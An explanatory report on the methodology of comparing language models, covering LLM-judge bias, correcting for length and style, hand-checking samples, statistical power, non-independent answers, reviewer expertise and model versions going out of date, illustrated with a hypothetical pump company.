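The judge may still be right. The annotators decided whether the code change supported a comment, while a developer might give a thumbs-up out of politeness or because a comment prompted a useful idea. Developers also know the rest of the program, and a comment about code outside the change could be right even though the judge, which was given only the change, marked it unsupported. Developers may also have liked some comments without noticing that they were false. The pump company should decide whether it wants to predict what its engineers will like or what they would find if they checked the manual, and collect labels of that kind.

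### Agreement on answers and agreement on the winner

A company choosing between models can use a judge that makes many mistakes, as long as the mistakes affect all the models equally. Suppose model A gets 20% of its answers wrong and model B 40%, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on a quarter of each model's answers, both right and wrong ones. It will mark 35% of A's answers and 45% of B's as wrong. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, but with enough answers the judge will still rank A above B.

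An automated judge, like a human reviewer, can be right about nearly every answer and still pick the wrong model if it misses more of one model's errors. If model A gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and model B gets 14 of 100 wrong, a judge that misses 6 of B's errors and makes no other mistakes is right about 97% of the answers, but it prefers B because it finds only 8 errors there. The high kappas in *ClinHallu* therefore don't guarantee that its ranking of models is right. To check the ranking, the researchers would have to compare the judge's errors for each model separately.

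Using several judges doesn't solve this if they make the same mistakes. In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026) had eight models document a program library for medical physics. Four LLM judges from the same model families scored the results on nine criteria. The final scores ranged from 2.70 to 4.68 out of 5, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. The researchers take the judges' agreement as evidence that the ranking is reliable, but acknowledge that the lack of human experts is a key limitation.

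An expert who read some of the documentation might also have exposed a problem with the scoring. The formula reverses the hallucination score, as if a high score meant many hallucinations, but the discussion praises Gemini 2.5 Pro for its 3.52 and criticizes GPT-4.1-nano for its 1.23. If the discussion is right, the formula rewarded hallucination, although this criterion had a small weight. The formula also multiplies the score by 1.2 if sections average between 100 and 200 words, and by 1.0 if they average between 200 and 300. Section length could therefore reverse the ranking of two models, even if all four judges agreed about their quality.

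### Length, style and formatting

Some differences between LLM judges and human raters are regular enough to measure. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgements of six LLMs with people's ratings of about 2,800 answers and their preferences within 5,000 pairs of answers. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models.

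All six LLM judges gave long answers less credit than people did in both datasets. In the Arena data, they also gave less credit for creative and engaging answers and more for bold text. Earlier research had found that LLM judges favour long answers. Both findings can be true if people favour long answers even more, although Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier work comparing whole systems instead of single answers.

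Their correction assumes that the judge's score is a distorted version of the score people would give:

judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

The feature could be an answer's length, and the formula can include several features at once. β shows how strongly the judge responds to what people value, and γ how much the feature shifts its score. With some human ratings, the researchers can estimate both numbers and solve for the human score:

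human score = (judge's score − γ × feature) / β

Suppose β is 1 and a judge deducts 0.5 for each standard deviation by which an answer exceeds the average length. If the judge gives a score of 1.0 to an answer two standard deviations longer than average, the corrected score is 1.0 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0. For a yes-or-no verdict with a cut-off of zero, the method uses 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) to convert a score s into the probability that a person would accept the answer. The correction raises this probability from 73% to 88%.

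Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method with 20 to 320 human ratings. Rescaling the judges' scores, without using any features, brought them closer to people's scores and accounted for most of the improvement. On technical questions alone, the researchers found no statistically significant differences of style. That is mildly encouraging for the pump company, but there were fewer technical questions, so the test could have missed real differences.

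The correction brings a judge's scores closer to those of the people who supplied the ratings, so it also reproduces their faults. If the engineers overrate long, assertive answers, the corrected judge will too.

### Should people be the standard?

When an expert and an automated judge disagree, most of these studies treat the judge as wrong, with good reason. Experts can consult sources that the judge wasn't given, question the reference answer and notice a danger missing from the rubric. The Polish committee was not swayed by the fluent language and looked up the articles. The company's engineers will also have to work with the chosen model and repair any pump it damages, so their view of which errors matter should count for more than the judge's.

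But experts are an imperfect standard, as the poor agreement in *TrainShield* and the missed errors in the Stack Overflow study show. Suppose two engineers each give the right verdict on 80% of answers and err independently. They will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of answers. A perfect judge would agree with each of them on 80%, so a company that took either engineer as the standard would conclude that the judge was wrong on 20% of answers. If a judge agrees with both engineers more often than the engineers agree with each other, it may be better than either of them, or it may share a mistake that both tend to make.

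Maia Polo and colleagues expect human ratings to become a less dependable standard as tasks get harder, and point out that their method would work with any other standard. For questions of fact, the pump company can already check answers against the manual and the pump itself. Whoever does this to settle a disagreement between an engineer and the automated judge shouldn't know which verdict came from the software. For questions of judgement, there may be nothing better than asking several engineers.

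### Checking a sample by hand

The company can combine both methods by letting a judge read everything and having engineers check part of its work. Reading only the answers that the judge flags would be a mistake, because the errors it missed are among those it passed. The engineers should therefore read all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. For each model:

estimated errors = confirmed errors + passed answers × (errors found in the sample / answers in the sample)

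Suppose the judge has read 120 answers each from models A and B:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge flagged | 12 | 18 |
| Flags the engineers confirmed | 10 | 15 |
| Answers the judge passed | 108 | 102 |
| Passed answers the engineers read | 36 | 34 |
| Errors they found among these | 6 | 2 |
| Estimated errors in all passed answers | 18 | 6 |
| Estimated errors in total | 28 (23%) | 21 (18%) |

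The combined estimate favours B, although the judge's flags alone would have favoured A. The engineers read 100 answers instead of 240. The estimate depends on the sample, and finding two errors instead of three would change B's total by three.

The engineers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts while they read, or those verdicts will anchor their own. Someone can mix the flagged and passed answers and remove the labels. For questions where a mistake could injure someone, the engineers should read every answer, whether or not the judge flagged it. The company will also need a new sample whenever it changes the judge or adds a model, because the old sample shows only how the old judge performed on the models already tested.

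## What small samples of people and prompts can show

The pump company's 360 answers look like a large sample, but they answer only 40 questions, six engineers judge them, and they come from three models on one date. Every comparison of models draws four samples, and a large one can't make up for a small one:

| Sample | At the pump company | What a small sample leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Six engineers | Whether other qualified people would give the same verdicts |
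| Prompts | 40 questions | How the models would do on other questions |
| Outputs per prompt | Three answers from each model | Whether a model makes an error every time or only sometimes |
| Models at one date | Three versions | Whether the ranking will survive the next update |

If the engineers have time to read more, the company can add new questions or ask the same ones again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to compare the two options. For one model:

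variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of answers to each. Collecting more answers to each question reduces only the second term, because asking the same 40 questions again provides no information about other questions.

The next table gives the smallest gap in accuracy between two models that would be statistically significant in 80% of comparisons. Researchers usually call a gap significant if two equally good models would show one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The figures use Miller's example, in which each model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5.

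| Questions | Answers per question | Answers to read per model | Smallest gap found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 29 points |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 20 points |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 17 points |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 13 points |

If the company has time to read 120 answers per model, it would do better to ask 120 questions once than 40 questions three times. Miller's figures are slightly higher because of a mistake. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference between the models, but Miller reduces it by only a third. The paper's estimate of 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap should therefore be about 727.

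Repeated answers matter more for questions where a mistake could injure someone. If a model gives a wrong torque one time in ten, the error has a 27% chance of appearing at least once in three answers and an 88% chance in twenty. Setting the temperature to zero isn't a good substitute for repeats, because it reduces the variation between answers to the same question but increases the differences between questions. A model would then be right nearly every time on a true-or-false question it had answered correctly 60% of the time, and wrong nearly every time on one it had answered correctly 40% of the time.

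### How many focus groups are enough

Guest, Namey and McKenna (2017), in *How Many Focus Groups Are Enough?*, analysed 40 groups in which African American men in Durham, North Carolina, discussed how they look after their health and seek care. Two to three groups were enough to find more than 80% of the themes, and three to six to find 90%. Three groups also brought up all the most common themes.

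Hennink, Kaiser and Weber (2019), in *What Influences Saturation?*, found a similar pattern in ten groups of South Asian adults in Atlanta who discussed diabetes, diet and exercise. The first group raised 60% of the 50 issues, the first four raised 94%, and no new ones appeared after the sixth. Understanding the issues took longer. The researchers followed a selection of them from group to group until nobody added anything new, which took at least five groups for most issues. The first five groups had included younger and older people of both sexes. A third group of the same age and sex added something new on only one issue.

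According to *Riddle me this*, a blog post by the research organisation FHI 360 about the Durham findings, these numbers apply to each part of the population separately. If the pump company wanted the views of both design engineers and field technicians, it would need two or three groups of each. With six engineers it can hold only one group, which might find about 60% of the issues if the Atlanta results carried over.

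Findings about saturation in health focus groups may not carry over to model comparisons, because people discussing their health can draw on their whole lives, while engineers comparing models can only comment on the answers in front of them. Suppose 2% of a model's answers cite the wrong manual. A set of 18 answers has about a 30% chance of containing at least one of these errors, and showing the same set to ten more groups doesn't increase that chance. The discussions would reach saturation, but only on those 18 answers. If six groups each saw a different set of 18, there would be an 89% chance that at least one group saw such an error.

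The percentages also cover only themes that came up in at least one of Guest and colleagues' 40 groups. If none of the pump engineers opens the cited pages, false citations won't become a theme, however many sessions the company holds.

The number of focus groups that raise an issue doesn't measure how often it occurs in a model's answers. Hennink and colleagues called an issue highly prevalent if it came up in more than seven of their ten groups. A missing revision number could meet that threshold while affecting only 2% of answers.

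### When reviewers find no errors

A separate review of each answer gives the company counts, from which it can calculate how high the error rate might be. Suppose reviewers check 30 of a model's citations and find that all of them exist. If the model invents a share p of its citations, the chance of 30 real ones in a row is (1 − p)^30. This falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. The "rule of three" gives nearly the same answer more quickly:

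upper bound ≈ 3 / number of items checked = 3 / 30 = 10%

Donaldson and colleagues used a different formula in their study of life cycle assessment. They say that testing whether the models with no invented citations were really free of them requires at least about 1/H citations, where H is the unknown hallucination rate. But 1/H is the average number of citations a reviewer must check to find one invented citation. If H is 10%, that average is ten, yet there is a 35% chance that ten citations include no invented ones. Ten real citations in a row are consistent with a rate as high as 26%. To support their conclusion that the rate is below about 10%, the reviewers would have needed to check about 30 citations from each model, and more if invented citations tend to occur in the same answers.

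The bound also holds only if reviewers notice every error. If the pump engineers find no dangerous errors in a model's answers to 40 questions, the bound is 3 / 40 = 7.5%. If they catch only 60% of such errors, the bound rises to 7.5% / 0.60 = 12.5%. To lower the bound to 1%, they would have to read 300 independent answers without finding an error, even if they never missed one.

### Telling two models apart

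Comparing two error rates takes far more answers. The chance that a study finds a significant difference when there really is one of a given size is its power. For 80% power, each model needs about this many independent answers:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 37.5% takes about 212 answers per model (7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.2344) / 0.0156). Donaldson and colleagues had an average of about 15 reviews per model, which gives roughly 11% power to detect that difference. Smaller differences need larger samples. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that telling 50% from 57% takes 796 observations per condition.

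Studies that ask people which answer they prefer have the same problem. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, warns that an inconclusive result often means the study was too small, and doesn't show that the models are equally good. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, followed by this estimate of the number needed for 90% power:

n ≈ 2.63 / (share preferring the better model − 0.5)²

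If 56% of 50 pilot judgements favour one model, the formula gives a sample size of 731 judgements. But with such a small pilot, the true share could plausibly be from 42% to 70%. The study would need only 66 judgements if the true share were 70%, but more than 26,000 if it were 51%. It's safer for the pump company to decide how large a difference would change its choice and calculate the sample size from that. If it would pay more only for a model that engineers prefer at least 65% of the time, it needs about 117 judgements.

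Comparing many models increases the risk of finding differences that aren't real. Eleven models make 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs. If all eleven were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 2.75 statistically significant differences on average.

Suppose two models have 16 reviews each, and reviewers find problems in ten answers from one and four from the other. These rates, 62.5% and 25%, match the worst and best in the life cycle study. Two equally good models would show a gap this large about 3% or 7% of the time, depending on the statistical test. The gap might be interesting if someone had chosen these two models beforehand, but it is weak evidence if they are the most extreme of 55 pairs.

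*evalci* (2026) describes software that corrects for this across all the pairs, including any the user doesn't mean to report. Holm's method, one of the options, compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal) with 0.05 / 55, or about 0.0009. If it is below that threshold, the next smallest has to be below 0.05 / 54, and so on until one fails. The pump company has only three pairs, so its first threshold would be 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017.

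### Answers that aren't independent

These calculations assume that each judgement adds new information. The life cycle study's 168 reviews came from 17 people, or about ten per person, and a strict reviewer could push all ten scores down. A standard correction is:

effective sample = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

N is the number of reviews, m is the average number per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between two reviews by the same person. If we assume ρ is 0.1, the 168 reviews carry about as much information as 89 independent ones. For an overall error rate of 37%, the margin of error would grow from about 7 percentage points to 10. Donaldson and colleagues looked for reviewers who consistently scored higher or lower than the rest and found none, but with about ten reviews each, they could have missed a correlation that small.

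Questions can also overlap. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on multiple-choice questions about diagnosing faults in industrial equipment, such as chillers and pumps, from sensor patterns. One set of 5,180 questions came from only 118 rules written by engineers, and a model that recognized a rule tended to do well on most of the 44 or so questions based on it.

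De Silva and colleagues estimate that the 5,180 questions provide only about as much information as 130 independent ones. Their own margins of error suggest a higher figure, about 500. The margins are 3.2 times as wide when calculated from rules instead of questions, and a margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the effective sample is about 5,180 / 3.2² questions. The best models are too close to rank even when every question is treated as independent, which gives a p-value of 0.15 for the gap between the top two. Treating each rule as one unit raises it to 0.51.

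Ignoring such overlaps is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. To avoid this mistake, the pump company should average the scores for each model's three answers to a question before comparing the models, which leaves 40 results per model instead of 120.

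### Comparing answers to the same questions

Giving every model the same questions makes a comparison more precise, because a hard question lowers all their scores. Suppose each model answers 40 questions once, and A gets 34 right and B gets 27. The same totals can come from very different results:

| | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 26 | 21 |
| Only A right | 8 | 13 |
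| Only B right | 1 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equal | 4% | 17% |

Only the questions that exactly one model gets right help show which model is better. In the first case there are nine, and A gets eight of them right. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would be as likely as nine coin tosses landing on the same side at least eight times, which happens 4% of the time. In the second case, A gets 13 of 19 right, which is much less unusual. A test that used only each model's total score would give about 7% in both cases.

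Russo and colleagues published only the totals from their comparison of Mistral and Zephyr on railway specifications, so readers can't test whether the difference between the models is more than chance. They would need both models' scores on each question in both rounds. For each question, they could then average each model's two scores, subtract Mistral's average from Zephyr's, and test whether the 68 differences are centred on zero. The 136 scores per model aren't independent, because the second round used the same questions.

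Zephyr's lead was 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Assuming the second round added no new information, a rough calculation from the totals gives a 95% interval of about −0.11 to 0.39 if the models' scores were unrelated, or −0.04 to 0.32 if their correlation was 0.5. The interval would exclude zero only if the correlation were about 0.7 or higher. Zephyr may have been better, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

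### Who is missing

More reviews make a result more precise, but they can't correct for bias in who took part. Volunteers may be unusually keen on AI or hostile to it. Colleagues of the researchers may share their training and want the project to succeed. In the life cycle study, the self-declared experts could move on to another task without finishing a review. If they skipped the answers that were hardest to check, the results describe the easier ones.

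The ten engineers in the railway study worked for one company and chose to use the system in English, the language of the specifications, rather than their own language. When engineers at the company later wrote example questions and answers for training the model, some of them mixed the two languages. The study can't show how the models would handle questions in the engineers' own language, or whether another company would consider the same answers complete.

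How much this matters depends on who will use the results. The pump company is choosing a model for its own staff, so it doesn't need reviewers from other firms. But if only design engineers volunteer, it won't hear from the technicians who will follow the instructions in the field. Results from elsewhere should be used more cautiously, especially for terminology. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* covered several medical centres, and the models' ability to detect non-standard terms seemed to depend on each centre's vocabulary. The researchers recommend testing models on local reports.

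### When reviewers know less than the models

Even willing and experienced reviewers may not know enough. De Silva and colleagues gave 40 of their four-option questions to nine engineering practitioners from their research network, who couldn't look anything up. The practitioners averaged 45%. Their scores ranged from 25% to 67.5%, and 25% is no better than guessing. The 29 models averaged 56% on the same questions, and seven beat the best participant. With only 40 questions, none of those seven leads was statistically significant, but six models scored significantly above the human average.

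What people said about their experience didn't predict their scores. The three who reported only basic familiarity averaged 48%, and the six who reported some experience averaged 43%. The four participants who had worked with the kinds of equipment that dominated the test averaged 42%. Nine people are too few to show that experience doesn't help, but these results are a good reason not to rely on a questionnaire when choosing reviewers.

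De Silva and colleagues conclude that the test requires specialist knowledge. That is plausible, but no certified specialists took it, so the study can't show that they would do better. None of the nine participants chose the expected answer on 12 of the questions, and some of those answers may simply have been vague. One expected answer was "Larger AHU problem" (AHU means air handling unit). An example question in the paper offers both "Belts are loose or broken" and "Broken Belt" as options.

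Suppose an engineer on such a panel would pick the right option 45% of the time, and the model being judged picks it 75% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they will pick the same option only 38% of the time. An engineer who rejected every answer that differed from their own would reject 62% of the model's answers, although only 25% are wrong.

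Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. An engineer who doesn't remember a torque figure can still look it up in the manual and reject a wrong one, so the company should let its engineers use the manual when it tests them with planted errors. If they still can't find the errors, more engineers with the same knowledge won't help much. For a question such as why a pump vibrates, the company could ask the bearing manufacturer or take the pump apart.

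### Models that change before the results appear

The sample of models goes out of date fastest. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models between 2023 and November 2026. At publication, the median age of the newest model in each study was 474 days. Among publications from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

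Faster peer review would help only a little. Of the journal articles published after the release of the tested model's successor, 81% were also submitted after that release. Human assessment of the models' answers may not be the main cause of delay either. Before peer review, models were a median of 315 days old in studies with human assessment and 261 days old in those with automated assessment, but this difference could be due to chance. Gabashvili could identify the type of assessment in only 40% of these studies.

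Sometimes nobody can repeat a study because the developer has retired the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counts 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the developer had already retired the model when the paper was published, or retired it or planned to within the next two years. A model can also change while keeping its name. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) cites a test of identifying prime numbers on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions.

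An old result can still be a sound record of what happened. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends separating such records from claims about what models can do now. The railway study appeared in October 2026 but tested versions of Mistral and Zephyr from spring 2024. Its scores are evidence about those versions, but a company can't use them to decide which model to use today.

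If its supplier allows it, the pump company should stay on a fixed version of the chosen model and rerun its 40 questions before any upgrade. The engineers can then compare the old and new versions' answers without knowing which is which. They should also add some new questions each time, because a model that does well on the original 40 may do worse on others.

### What to report

Many published studies leave out the information readers need to judge a sample. Carlsen and Glenton reviewed 220 focus group articles in *What about N?* (2011), and only 37 tried to explain the number of groups. In 28 of those, the researchers said they had reached saturation, but several didn't seem to have analysed the discussions as they went along, which is how researchers normally tell when to stop.

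Standard forms can help researchers report how a study was done. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of how well software detects changes of meaning in legal sentences, includes a completed form with fields for how many evaluators took part, whether they were experts, whether they were paid and whether the researchers already knew them. The form also has a field for the study's statistical power, which was 0.33 for a comparison of the two best automated metrics.

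A report on a comparison of models should include at least the following:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | How many took part, how the organisers found them, their ties to the organisers, and how they did on answers with known errors |
| Focus groups | How many groups met, who was in each, which answers they saw, and how many new themes each group added |
| Prompts | How many there were, where they came from, how the organisers chose them, and which ones overlap |
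| Outputs | How many answers each model gave to each prompt, and with what settings and source documents |
| Models | The exact version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" instead of "GPT-4o", and the date of the test |
| Reviews | Who read which answers, how many reviews each model received, and how many the organisers excluded and why |
| Results | Every model's score on every prompt, with margins of error that allow for repeated prompts and reviewers |
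| Comparisons | How many pairs of models the organisers compared, and the smallest difference the study could reliably detect |
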